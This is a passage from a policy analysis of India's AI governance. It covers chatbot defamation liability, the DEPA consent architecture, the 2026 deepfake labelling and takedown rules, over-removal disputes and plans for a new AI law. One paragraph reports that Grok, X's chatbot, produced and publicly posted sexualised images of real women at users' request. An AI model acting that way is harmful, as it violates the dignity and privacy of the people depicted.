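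**A chatbot's false and damaging statement.** Suppose a customer asks a chatbot which local shops to avoid, and it falsely says that the shopkeeper in the earlier example sells adulterated milk. Defamation law covers false accusations, but it is much less clear who made this one. A criminal prosecution requires intent to harm the shopkeeper's reputation, or knowledge or reason to believe that the accusation would harm it. That is hard to prove against a company whose staff had never seen the sentence. In a civil suit, the shopkeeper would have to show that the developer, or the company that built the app on the developer's model, counts as the publisher.

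The company probably cannot use safe harbour, the defence that would protect a site hosting a user's video. The committee's Guidelines conclude that section 79 appears not to protect many systems that generate or modify content. That helps the shopkeeper, but he would still have to establish who published the accusation, a question no Indian statute settles. The company might face a lawsuit over any of the millions of answers its chatbot gives each day. Both therefore have reason to want a clearer law.

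The committee agrees and recommends amending the IT Act to define how AI systems are classified, what their developers, deployers and users must do, and how liability is divided among them. Only Parliament can amend an Act, so the committee is calling for legislation even though it opposes a separate AI law. The disagreement is over whether to make targeted changes to existing statutes or pass a new one devoted to AI.

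### Building legal requirements into software

The committee hopes the techno-legal approach will let software take over part of enforcement. It summarizes this as "digital architecture enforces what law requires". Its worked example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing data with permission, which began in finance.

Suppose a tailor applies for a loan, and the lender wants six months of her bank statements. If she handed over copies, she would have little control over what the lender did with them. Under DEPA, she instead approves the request through a licensed go-between, which issues a consent token, a digitally signed record of which data she agrees to share, with whom, for what purpose and for how long. Her bank checks the token and sends only the data it covers, encrypted so that the go-between cannot read them. The system logs each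 step. Before any data move, the software therefore checks that the lender has her consent for a specific purpose, as the law requires.

DEPA for AI Training adapts this idea to developers. Suppose a developer wants to train a diagnostic model on a million chest scans held by a group of hospitals. The hospitals and the developer sign a digital contract that fixes the permitted use. The developer then sends its model to a secure computing environment, which checks the permissions and trains the model on the scans. The developer receives the trained model but never holds the scans, and statistical techniques limit how much the model can reveal about any one patient. An auditor can later check the records to see who used which data and for what purpose.

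The committee acknowledges that privacy-protecting techniques can make a model perform worse on some benchmarks, and that DEPA does little about what happens after training. For example, a model trained on properly licensed scans can still miss a tumour. The committee therefore wants DEPA to operate alongside bias audits, transparency requirements and sector rules.

DEPA's design imposes other limits. It can control only data that pass through it, so a developer that copies text and pictures from the open web needs no token. A patient who withdraws consent can stop future training on her scan, but researchers are still working on ways to remove the scan's influence from a model already trained on it. Engineers can also encode an expiry date far more easily than a standard such as fairness, which people dispute case by case. The approach therefore suits data protection much better than defamation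 or discrimination.

Krishnan unveiled a handbook on DEPA for AI Training at the end of October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Under the Guidelines, developers may explore such tools but do not have to use them.

### What sector regulators have done

Banking is the best example for Ravindran's committee, and there the regulator acted first. In August 2025 a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published the FREE-AI report on AI in finance, from which Ravindran's committee adapted its seven principles. According to the Guidelines, the report calls for each bank's board to approve a policy on how the bank chooses, runs and supervises its AI systems, including those it buys from suppliers, and to review the policy every year. Banks would also add threats such as tampering with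 training data to their cybersecurity plans and report AI failures, including biased results, through a tiered system.

The Reserve Bank's committee also favoured a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off errors, reasoning that banks will hide their mistakes if they expect to be punished for each one. Borrowers may disagree, since even a one-off error can lead to someone losing their home. Ravindran's committee noted the recommendation but left such choices to each regulator and stressed that the rule of law was "paramount".

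The FREE-AI report advises the Reserve Bank and does not bind lenders. But the Reserve Bank licenses and inspects banks, and it can turn the report's recommendations into binding directions without a new Act. Its 2022 rules on digital lending already require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions. These powers are good evidence for the sector approach, because they combine the regulator's expertise with legal force that MeitY's voluntary measures lack.

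Other sectors are further behind. The securities regulator issued a consultation paper on AI in June 2025. The telecom regulator did not release its "Draft Guidelines on the Responsible Use of AI in the Telecommunication Systems" until 30 October 2026 (Rai, 2026, *TRAI & AI*), almost a year after the Guidelines. The document is still a draft, and its title indicates that it covers AI in telecom systems, not the chatbots that people reach through them.

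The arrangement is weakest for general-purpose chatbots. Sector regulators cover generative AI less than other kinds of AI, although it is the kind that many Indians use most directly. Someone may ask the same chatbot about a rash and then about a loan, but the company that runs it is neither a hospital nor a bank. Responsibility falls mainly on MeitY, which has to work with the IT Act, and the committee found it unclear how that Act applies to such systems.

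### Which parts of the plan exist

The committee sorted its proposals into short-, medium- and long-term steps but set no dates for them. The table shows where the main legal and institutional steps stood in early December 2026.

| Step | Planned stage | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Group to coordinate AI policy across ministries | Short term | Established in April 2026 |
| Expert committee to advise the group | Short term | Established in April 2026 |
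| Indian system for classifying AI risks | Short term | No published version reported |
| Master circular explaining which laws apply to AI | Short term | No published version reported |
| Clear liability rules for developers, deployers and users | Short term | Not in place |
| Amendments to close gaps in the law | Medium term | IT Rules amended in February 2026, but no amendment to section 79 for AI |
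| New laws for emerging risks | Long term | Announced in October 2026, with the consultation paper unpublished |

The government has therefore announced the last step before completing several of the first ones. The master circular should be among the easiest to complete because it would only explain existing law, and it would probably help small companies without lawyers the most. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which is meant to supply technical expertise, already existed when the committee wrote its plan. Work on copyright is also behind schedule. A government committee promised a second paper on AI by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

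The coordinating group differs from the one the committee proposed. The committee wanted the Principal Scientific Adviser to chair it and suggested seats for the central bank, the telecom and securities regulators, the competition authority and the Data Protection Board. The government instead created the AI Governance and Economic Group, with Vaishnaw as chairman. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists ten members, none from those regulators. The government also gave the group economic tasks, such as assessing AI's effect on jobs and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

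Nadkarni reports that the regulators' absence has raised doubts about how comprehensive the arrangement is. The official answer, in IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, is that they keep their roles in their own fields. This has some merit, since staying off a minister's committee may help a regulator remain independent of the minister. But the policy depends on regulators to enforce it, and they have no seat on the body that is supposed to find the gaps between regulators.

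The expert committee has only an advisory role. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) describes its job as turning technical and policy questions into guidance for AIGEG. Krishnan chairs the committee, and its members include Ravindran and representatives of three industry associations.

Within two weeks of the group's creation, unnamed officials were describing a different policy. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that they expected the group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. The plan was at an early stage, but one official said that AI posed "a different set of challenges" from those that India's existing rules for internet companies address.

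### The enforcement problem and the government's reply

Critics object that a careless company can ignore voluntary measures. Companies that already have staff assessing risks are the most likely to publish a risk report. A careless company has little to gain from a certificate, and outsiders may not notice what it does. A job applicant rejected by an automated system often does not know that the employer used AI, so she is unlikely to complain or sue, even if existing laws against discrimination cover her case.

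The government concedes much of this. The Press Information Bureau's official explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (February 2026), acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". It adds that liability among developers, deployers and users is not clear enough, and that people often have no effective way to complain.

There is little evidence on what companies do. Jha (2026), in *India's Enterprise AI Investment Jumps 119%, Governance Measures Lag Behind*, reports that only 22 percent of firms have proper AI governance systems, although their spending on AI more than doubled in a year. This suggests that most firms were not voluntarily adopting safeguards as fast as they were adopting AI. It does not show that the Guidelines failed, because the report does not compare firms before and after their release.

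The government gave its main defence on 19 December 2025, when junior minister Jitin Prasada answered a question in the Rajya Sabha. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), he said that sector regulators remained responsible for enforcement and that the Guidelines relied on the IT Act, the DPDP Act and sector rules. He confirmed that the Guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies under statute. The government was also funding research on tools to detect deepfakes and protect privacy.

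Prasada was right that the Guidelines' voluntary status does not exempt companies from existing law. A bank that uses AI to mislead borrowers is still answerable to the Reserve Bank. But his claim that the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" is too strong. A non-binding document cannot forbid anything, and no official list of high-risk systems existed, because the committee had only recommended that India develop a way of classifying risks. Any restriction therefore has to come from another law. Relying on other laws is reasonable for a bank's lending model but works poorly for a general-purpose chatbot.

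Prasada also said that a general AI law was not required "at this stage". The committee had made the same reservation in the Guidelines by basing its advice on "the current assessment of risks". Vaishnaw's announcement of October 2026 is therefore consistent with their reasoning if the risks had grown enough in the intervening ten months to change that assessment.

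## The case for binding duties to label and remove AI-generated content

Three months after releasing its voluntary Guidelines, MeitY issued binding rules for deceptive images, video and audio. Its 10 February 2026 amendment to the IT Rules requires companies to label realistic synthetic content, stop people from using their services to make or spread unlawful synthetic content, and remove unlawful material within hours. The amendment took effect on 20 February, which left companies ten days to prepare (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, 2026).

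### Why platforms should answer for deceptive content

Supporters of binding duties point to harms that generative AI already causes. A fake nude picture of a student or a fake video of a candidate does most of its damage within hours. A court can punish the creator later, but that doesn't undo the damage, and the creator may be anonymous or abroad. The companies that run the image tool and the platform are much easier to find and can act at once.

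Voluntary measures suit this problem badly because a platform that blocks convincing fakes loses some of the posts that keep people watching, while a rival that does nothing keeps those posts. A binding duty removes the rival's advantage. It also leaves developers free to train and release models, so supporters of the Guidelines can accept it as a rule about one use of AI. The Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026) similarly sees the amendment as a targeted guardrail that fits the government's sector-by-sector approach.

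A dispute over Grok, the chatbot built into X, made the case more pressing. In January 2026 people were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. MeitY sent X a notice demanding that it remove the images and report back within 72 hours. The notice also cited X's existing duty to report certain offences to the authorities, according to Nishith Desai Associates. X removed images and accounts, and in mid-January it stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Regulators in several other countries were pressing X over the same images, so these changes cannot be attributed to India's notice alone.

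The episode supports both sides. MeitY got a response under its existing rules, which suggests that it did not need new ones. But the response came after the images had spread, and those rules did not expressly require AI tool providers to prevent such images.

### What counts as synthetic

MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) define "synthetically generated information" as audio, images or video created or altered with a computer that appear "real, authentic or true". The content must also show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing, which excludes obvious cartoons. The definition does not mention AI, so it covers skilful edits made in ordinary photo software.

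Text does not count either, as MeitY confirmed in its FAQs. The labelling duty therefore would not have covered Gemini's 2024 answer about Modi, and it does not cover a chatbot's false accusation against a shopkeeper. Yet IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that junior minister Jitin Prasada listed synthetic text among the threats when he defended the amendment in the Lok Sabha in August 2026.

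The definition has three exclusions:

- routine or good-faith editing that does not materially change the meaning, such as brightening a photograph or reducing background noise
- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, and teaching or research material, unless it produces a false document or record
- changes that only improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability and leave every material part of the original alone

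These exclusions settle most everyday cases. Subtitles need no label, and a forged degree certificate is not exempt just because it is a document. Dubbing is harder to classify. If a party uses AI to dub its leader's Hindi speech into Tamil in the leader's cloned voice, the result is a translation, but also a recording of words the leader never spoke. Nishith Desai Associates expect similar difficulty with satire and re-enactments, because people differ on whether a clip could pass for real.

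### What companies must prevent and what they must label

The amendment forbids some synthetic content even with a label. The ban covers anything that breaks an Indian law, and specifically includes sexual images of children, intimate images made or shared without consent, obscene material, false documents, content about obtaining weapons or explosives, and false depictions of real people or events that are likely to deceive. A company whose service lets people create or share synthetic content must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop them from making or spreading such material.

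Other synthetic content must carry a label that viewers easily notice or, if it is audio, begin with a spoken notice. Where technically feasible, the company must also embed permanent metadata (information stored in the file) or a similar mark, including a unique identifier that shows which company's system made or altered the content. The identifier does not have to reveal the user, although under MeitY's March 2024 advisory content was also supposed to be traceable to its first maker. The company may not let users remove the label or the metadata.

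Before a post appears, platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India must also ask the user whether it is synthetic and check the answer with suitable technical tools. If the user says yes, or the check shows that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it.

The penalty is the loss of safe harbour. A large platform fails in its due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that breaks the rules. MeitY added that the platform is responsible for taking "reasonable and proportionate" measures. Nishith Desai Associates find it unclear what counts as knowledge, and whether a platform could lose its protection for an honest failure to detect a fake. The word "reasonable" favours a platform that has a working system and misses one video, but the platform would find out whether a judge agreed only after being sued.

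MeitY removed one legal risk for platforms. Section 79 protects services that do not select or alter what they carry, so a platform that screened uploads could have worried that it would lose safe harbour by doing so. Under the amendment, removing content to comply with the rules does not break that condition.

The duties are weakest at the point where synthetic content is made. They bind intermediaries, but it remains unsettled which AI services count as intermediaries. X fairly clearly does, because it runs both Grok and the platform on which Grok's pictures appeared. A company that offers only an image generator could argue that the rules do not apply to it because it carries nobody else's content. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer uses no intermediary until they post the result.

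### How the draft changed

MeitY had published a draft for comment in October 2025. The final text is easier on companies in some respects and harder in others.

| Subject | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Covered | Excluded |
| Size of label | At least 10 percent of the content | "Prominent", with no minimum size |
| Services with duties over synthetic content | Those that let users create or alter it | Also those that let users publish, send or share it |
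| Deadline after an official notice | No change proposed | Cut from 36 hours to three |

An inspector can measure whether a label covers 10 percent of the screen, but a label that size would hide a good part of a video on a small phone. The flexible standard spoils fewer pictures but will cause more arguments about what counts as prominent. The wider scope could matter more. Nishith Desai Associates say it may bring in messaging apps and cloud storage, where encryption may prevent providers from seeing users' files. It is hard to say what measures would be reasonable for those services.

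The October consultation did not cover the three-hour deadline. Industry bodies asked MeitY for talks about the new deadlines after it had issued them.

### The removal deadlines

The amendment shortened four deadlines. The period depends on who asks for removal and what the content is.

| Who starts the clock | Material | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court, or an authorised official in writing | Any unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
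| The person shown or impersonated | Nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including altered images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A user asking for removal | Most other content that the IT Rules prohibit | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| A user with any other complaint | Anything else about the service | 15 days | 7 days |

None of these limits is specific to AI. The three-hour limit applies to any content that a court or official has identified as unlawful, whether it is a deepfake, a genuine video, a cartoon or a written post. MeitY introduced it in an amendment about synthetic content, but the limit may mostly affect content made without AI.

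Central and state governments can both authorise officials to send notices. A police notice must come from a specially authorised officer of at least Deputy Inspector General, a senior rank. A private person can trigger the two-hour deadline but not the three-hour one. This is a significant exception to the principle from *Shreya Singhal* that a platform may wait for a court or the government before it acts. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself does not have to go to an official or a judge first, as the defamed shopkeeper does.

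### A fake video of a candidate

Suppose that during a state election campaign someone uses an online AI tool to make a video of a candidate admitting to taking bribes, and posts it on a large platform at 9 a.m. The candidate complains to the platform at 9:40, and an authorised police officer sends a notice at 10:30.

| Actor | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Company running the AI tool | Use reasonable measures to stop users from making the video | Before the video exists |
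| Person posting it | Declare that it is synthetic | Before it appears at 9 a.m. |
| Platform | Check the declaration and use reasonable measures to keep out deceptive fakes | Before it appears at 9 a.m. |
| Platform, after the candidate's complaint | Act on the impersonation | 11:40 a.m. |
| Platform, after the officer's notice | Remove the video | 1:30 p.m. |
| Platform, after removal under the notice | Use technical measures to find identical copies | Continuing |

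The person posting the video will probably lie in his declaration. If the platform's software detects both the lie and the deception, a label is not enough, because the amendment forbids deceptive depictions of real people. If it misses the lie, the video goes up without a label. No removal deadline starts at upload, so the video can stay up all day if nobody complains and the platform does not notice it.

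Here the candidate's complaint sets the earlier deadline. Under the old limits, the platform would have had until 9:40 the next morning to act on the complaint and until 10:30 the next evening to obey the officer. In the last days of a campaign, those longer limits could let more voters see the video before they vote.

The officer's notice matters more once copies of the video appear. Rule 4(4) requires large platforms to use technical measures to find content "exactly identical" to what they have removed after an official notice or court order. Under the old version, they only had to "endeavour" to do so. The rule does not cover content that a platform removes solely because the victim complained. Without the notice, the candidate would have to report each copy. Even with it, a supporter of the rival party could crop the video by a few pixels and argue that the copy was no longer identical.

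### Removals since February

Meta's figures show the largest change. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that the company restricted 5.44 million items on Facebook and Instagram in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The new rules were in force for only a little over four months of the first half of 2026. Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to the volume of legal requests.

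If Meta is right, the 5.44 million items come from far fewer official decisions, each of which now removes many posts. A fraudster who posts the same fake investment advert from ten thousand accounts would add ten thousand to the count. The total therefore cannot show how often officials or Meta's software made a mistake. Indonesia's total was higher, at 20.6 million, but more than 20 million of those restrictions concerned gambling.

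Other figures suggest that official requests are also numerous. Google received requests covering more than 65,000 items in India in the same six months, its highest total so far. Sinha (2026) reports in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that government agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or more than 1,900 a day, and that state authorities accounted for 82 percent of them.

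These totals are good evidence that the removal powers have had a large effect. However, they do not separate synthetic content from the rest or cover labelling, so they provide almost no evidence on whether Indians now see fewer deepfakes or can recognise them more easily.

### Labels that come off

A label or metadata tag helps only if it stays with the content. A screenshot doesn't copy the original file's metadata, and some apps discard metadata when they compress an upload. A user can crop out a visible label or cover it with a sticker. An invisible watermark, a pattern that software hides in the picture or sound itself, usually survives more handling. However, heavy editing can weaken it, and a platform needs the right detector to read it. The amendment forbids companies from helping users remove these marks, but it cannot stop someone from removing them with separate software.

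The government's partial answer is to require metadata only where technically feasible and to make large platforms check uploads even if the original label is gone. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) reports that the government has also introduced its own detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak. A second check is sensible, but detectors miss some AI-generated content and flag some authentic content. Nishith Desai Associates expect cautious platforms to label so much that users stop paying attention to the labels.

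Labels therefore work best on honest users, such as an advertiser who uses a synthetic actor and has no reason to hide it. They also help a platform recognise content whose maker did not remove the marks. They do little against the person in the example above, and could even help him if viewers come to assume that unlabelled videos are genuine. India has to rely on the prohibition on deceptive content and the removal deadlines to deal with him, so the objections to fast removal matter more than the technical weakness of labels.

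### Three hours to judge a notice

Lawyers and free-speech groups object that nobody can properly assess a legal question in three hours. A notice may arrive at night, in any of India's languages, and concern a law the platform's staff have never applied. Smaller services face the same deadline as Meta, so a forum with two staff needs someone on call around the clock.

According to Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, officials reply that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. This is convincing for the fake confession or an intimate image, because most viewers may see such content on the first day, and removing it on the second achieves little. It is much less convincing for a two-year-old article that an official considers defamatory. Another day online would make little difference to the person it describes but would give the publisher time to object.

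The government could also answer that a court or senior officer has already made the legal judgement, so the platform only has to carry it out. But then the platform no longer provides much of a check on a bad notice. This answer also does not apply to the two-hour limit, under which the platform must judge a private complaint itself. Nudity is usually easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell whether a comedian's impression of a minister is unlawful impersonation.

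A better rule would set the deadline by the kind of harm. MeitY already does this for private complaints, where sexual images and impersonation have a shorter deadline than other content. It could do the same for official notices, keeping three hours for intimate images, fraud and election deepfakes, and allowing more time for everything else.

### Lawful posts caught by the system

Critics of section 79 had already noticed that it gives companies an incentive to delete lawful posts rather than risk losing safe harbour. The amendment strengthens that incentive because it protects companies that remove content to comply with the rules and sets no penalty for removing too much.

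The best-known complaint comes from the youth wing of Congress, India's main opposition party. Its social media head, Manu Jain, petitioned the Delhi High Court on 25 November 2026 to strike down the new Rule 4(4). According to Jha (2026), in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*, Meta had blocked party workers' posts, including birthday wishes and a wedding invitation. Jain says the posts had only the name or photograph of the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi, in common, and alleges that Meta's system uses these as keywords. Meta blocked a post about Gandhi's lecture at the University of Chicago and restored it the same day.

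The keyword allegation is the weaker part of the petition. Congress workers post about Gandhi constantly, so most sets of their blocked posts would feature him whatever the reason for the blocking. Matching software could also catch a harmless post that reuses a photograph or music from one that Meta had removed. But a birthday greeting is very unlikely to be an exact copy of something unlawful. Unless Meta or the government can produce the originals that the posts matched, the posts are good evidence that the system catches more than Rule 4(4) requires.

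Other users have similar complaints. Sinha reports that Instagram restricted the political cartoonist Satish Acharya's account from September to October and withheld posts about a memoir by former Congress party president Sonia Gandhi. It also restricted two videos in which the legal news site LiveLaw reported on Supreme Court proceedings. LiveLaw brought its own challenge to Rule 4(4), and the Delhi High Court issued notice on 19 November, requiring the other side to respond (LiveLaw, 2026).

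The government can point out that Rule 4(4) covers only identical content and requires human oversight and regular reviews of the tools for accuracy and bias. It also says, according to Surya and Usmani in *Blocked, never told why*, that most removals over the past two years concerned financial fraud, sexual abuse of children, and offences against women and children. But the Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC), a digital rights group, found that most of the content removed after a wave of youth protests in 2026 was political. Both claims can be true, because the government's covers two years and SFLC's covers a much shorter period of political conflict. Even if nearly all removals are justified, the few mistaken ones do serious damage when they affect a government's critics during a protest or a campaign.

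Meta calls its system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining. If the software matches too loosely, Meta could fix much of the problem without a change in the law. But it has little reason to hurry while the law penalises platforms only for the unlawful posts they leave up.

### Officials who decide what is unlawful

The most serious objection is that officials can have speech removed without first going to a judge. Since well before the AI boom, section 69A of the IT Act has let the central government do this by ordering platforms to block content, but only on listed grounds such as national security and public order. The Supreme Court upheld that section in *Shreya Singhal* because it limited the grounds and required written reasons and a chance for the affected speaker to be heard.

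The government has since created a second route that avoids these limits. In 2023 it let central and state agencies, including the police, send notices about content that is unlawful under any law. In 2024 it opened Sahyog, an online portal for sending these notices to platforms. The February amendment then gave platforms less time to comply and required large ones to look for copies. A single notice may now remove thousands of posts rather than one, before the original author has had any chance to reply.

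The government's legal defence rests on the difference between an order and a notice. A platform that defies a section 69A order commits an offence, while one that ignores a notice loses only its safe harbour for that content and can still argue in court that the content was lawful. The distinction is real, but a large platform rarely has reason to risk losing safe harbour over one user's post.

The government also says it has added safeguards. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) describes changes, in force since 15 November 2025, that are meant to make removals transparent, proportionate and accountable. Officials must now give reasons in their notices, and police officers who send them must be of senior rank. This improves on the old system, in which a junior officer could demand removal without giving reasons. But the safeguards operate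 inside the government, so users get no hearing and often never see the reasons. The messages that Congress workers received mentioned an automated system and legal requirements but did not identify any order. Surya and Usmani report that a request for details of Sahyog notices under India's freedom of information law went unanswered.

X, which calls Sahyog a "censorship portal", challenged it in the Karnataka High Court. A single judge dismissed the case in September 2025, partly because the constitutional right to free speech belongs to citizens and X is a foreign company. X appealed, and Vengattil and Kalra describe the dispute as ongoing in November 2026. Jain does not face the citizenship obstacle, so his petition may force a court to decide whether the system violates Indian users' rights.

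Meta opposed Jain's petition on 3 December. Its lawyer argued that Jain should first have used the complaints procedure in the IT Rules, and that his dispute over the law was with the government (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). The court listed the case for 18 January 2027, shortly before the state elections in which Congress expects to depend on Facebook and Instagram to reach voters.

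## The case for new legislation

The February 2026 amendment used much of the power that the IT Act gives MeitY over generative AI. It does not settle who is liable when a chatbot defames someone, or cover developers that do not carry other people's content. MeitY cannot close those gaps with more rules, because rules cannot go beyond their parent Act. By October 2026, Vaishnaw and Krishnan were among those calling for a new statute, though both had played down the need for one a year earlier.

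### The Digital India Act

In March 2023, Chandrasekhar presented MeitY's plan in Bengaluru for a Digital India Act that would replace the whole IT Act and regulate some AI. About four weeks later, Vaishnaw told Parliament in a written reply that the ministry was not considering a law to regulate AI.

The plan, a set of slides rather than a draft bill, would have sorted intermediaries into types, such as online marketplaces, search engines, gaming sites and AI services, and given each type its own duties. Chandrasekhar asked whether intermediaries should have safe harbour at all. He also proposed protections for children, a right against automated decision-making and a specialised body to decide online disputes.

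Mohanty and Sahu note in *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024) that the blueprint referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". The government would have set up a framework for testing the quality of such systems and held companies accountable for their algorithms. MeitY did not define "high-risk", so it was unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot would count.

No bill followed. In December 2023 Chandrasekhar said there was not enough time before the 2024 election for the consultation the subject needed. He lost his race for the Lok Sabha in that election and left the government. Singh (2025) shows in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* that the plan had made no progress by the end of 2025, and Chambers and Partners' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) still lists it as a draft.

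The plan's breadth probably also held it back. A bill to replace the IT Act would have reopened the rules on safe harbour, content removal and cybercrime, so almost every large online company had something to lose. The AI proposals therefore had to wait for older disputes that had little to do with AI. Meanwhile, MeitY could amend the IT Rules in a few months. A narrower AI law would avoid those disputes, but Nadkarni thinks the government may still include its AI provisions in the IT Act's replacement.

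### How the government changed its mind

When MeitY released the Guidelines in November 2025, Krishnan said that "regulation is not the priority today". He added that the government would "not be found wanting" if legislation became necessary (Aryan, *Centre's primary focus is to ensure AI innovation*, 2025). A few weeks earlier, Vaishnaw had told the NDTV World Summit in Delhi that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" (NDTV, *India will have deepfake regulations very soon*, 2025).

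Vaishnaw departed from this position in June 2026, telling a news agency, "I do think there is a requirement for a new law". His reason was that the world of AI was very different from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the IT Act. exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026) reports that he was already discussing the matter with industry. The Act was nearly as old when the government chose to rely on it the previous November, so its age does not explain the change.

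On 3 July, Krishnan said at a cybersecurity event that "we may need to make a new law", according to Kumar. Six days later, he said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting, Nadkarni reports.

Later that month he said the United States had been the loudest voice against regulating AI, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models", meaning the most capable models and those close to them. IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports that he wanted a "well-calibrated set of rules" and warned that designing them would take time. Officials had exchanged views with the European Union and with members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that also deals with access to computing resources.

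The American example shows that regulating AI would not in itself put India out of step with the leading AI power. It is less useful as a model for the law itself, because restricting who may use a powerful system is a different task from compensating someone a chatbot has defamed. India also has far fewer frontier models of its own to restrict, and an Indian statute cannot require the US government to let Indian companies use American ones.

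On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, which he said would "form the basis for the regulations on AI", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). On 23 October he returned to the NDTV summit and said AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them and did not explain what had prompted the change.

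Cyberattacks are a plausible explanation. In June, the Reserve Bank told banks to examine their exposure to attacks using frontier models, and Krishnan said at a cybersecurity event that the time for regulation was "getting right". Deepfakes, which Vaishnaw emphasized most in October, were not new, and MeitY had issued binding rules on them eight months earlier.

### The delayed consultation paper

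No paper appeared that month. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had cited developments in advanced AI models, and linked the delay to global concerns over AI and encryption. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and government records, so a model that helped people break it would put all of them at risk. If the October plan dealt mainly with deepfakes, MeitY had good reason to add a part on frontier models.

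This is a weaker reason for holding back the whole paper. A consultation paper is not binding, so the ministry could have published one that invited comments on encryption, then changed the bill as the risks became clearer. Models will also keep improving, so waiting for them to stop changing may delay the paper indefinitely.

Vaishnaw's October speeches are the main evidence of what the consultation paper will cover. The table combines the accounts in Business Standard, IANS and Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026).

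| Subject | What Vaishnaw said | What was still open in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | It would be the most important subject | Which systems the law would cover, and whether developers would have to test frontier models |
| Deepfakes | They are becoming more convincing and lead people to believe and do wrong things | What a law would add to the February 2026 rules |
| Psychological harm | People have associated AI with certain psychological disorders | Whether chatbot companies would owe their users a duty of care |
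| Skills | Workers need training, and no section of society should fall behind | Whether a regulatory law should deal with training at all |
| Industry's role | Companies should bear most of the responsibility | The penalties, and which body would impose them |

The last row leaves the most important choice open. According to Free Press Journal, Vaishnaw said that "the bulk of the responsibility has to be on industry", which could mean that companies will pay for the harm their systems cause. In Business Standard's account, industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations", which sounds more like companies writing and enforcing their own rules. Making companies pay for harm would be a major change, but a law that let them regulate themselves could be much like the Guidelines in statutory form.

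The government can carry out some of its plans without a new Act. Vaishnaw also said on 8 October that it would approve a list of companies and let only those companies bid for AI projects in central and state departments. A month later, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. A government can set these conditions when it is the customer, but it has no comparable power over a chatbot that people download themselves.

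### Parliament's authority

The democratic argument for a statute is that Parliament, not a ministry, should decide how much power the state has over AI companies. A mid-2026 dispute over WhatsApp's plan to offer optional usernames shows why this matters. MeitY feared that criminals would use them to impersonate others. The ministry gave the company three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79, and asked it to postpone the Indian launch until the ministry had finished its consultation.

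The fear was reasonable, since fraudsters in India often pose as police officers, but no Act requires a messaging company to get approval for a new feature. Nadkarni reports that the episode raised the question of whether safe harbour had become a way of approving products before launch. MeitY had sought a similar power over AI models in March 2024, again without asking Parliament.

MeitY's proposal to make its advisories binding would extend this method. The proposal also covers directions, standard procedures and codes of practice, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Human Rights Watch and the Global Network Initiative have objected to the draft. Their objections support the view that any new duties should come from Parliament, but do not commit either organisation to backing an AI Act.

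If it introduced a bill, the government would have to say openly which powers it wanted. Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology could examine the text and invite companies, researchers and victims to comment. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), the committee's report on the subject, followed five hearings between January 2025 and January 2026, at which the listed witnesses all came from ministries and other public bodies.

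However, an Act does not guarantee much control over the ministry. Parliament passed Section 79 too, but left the government free to add conditions, which gave MeitY its present leverage. An AI law that required companies to take "such measures as the government may prescribe" would give the same practice Parliament's approval. The argument therefore supports only a statute that itself sets out the main duties and the limits of official power.

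### Remedies for people harmed by AI

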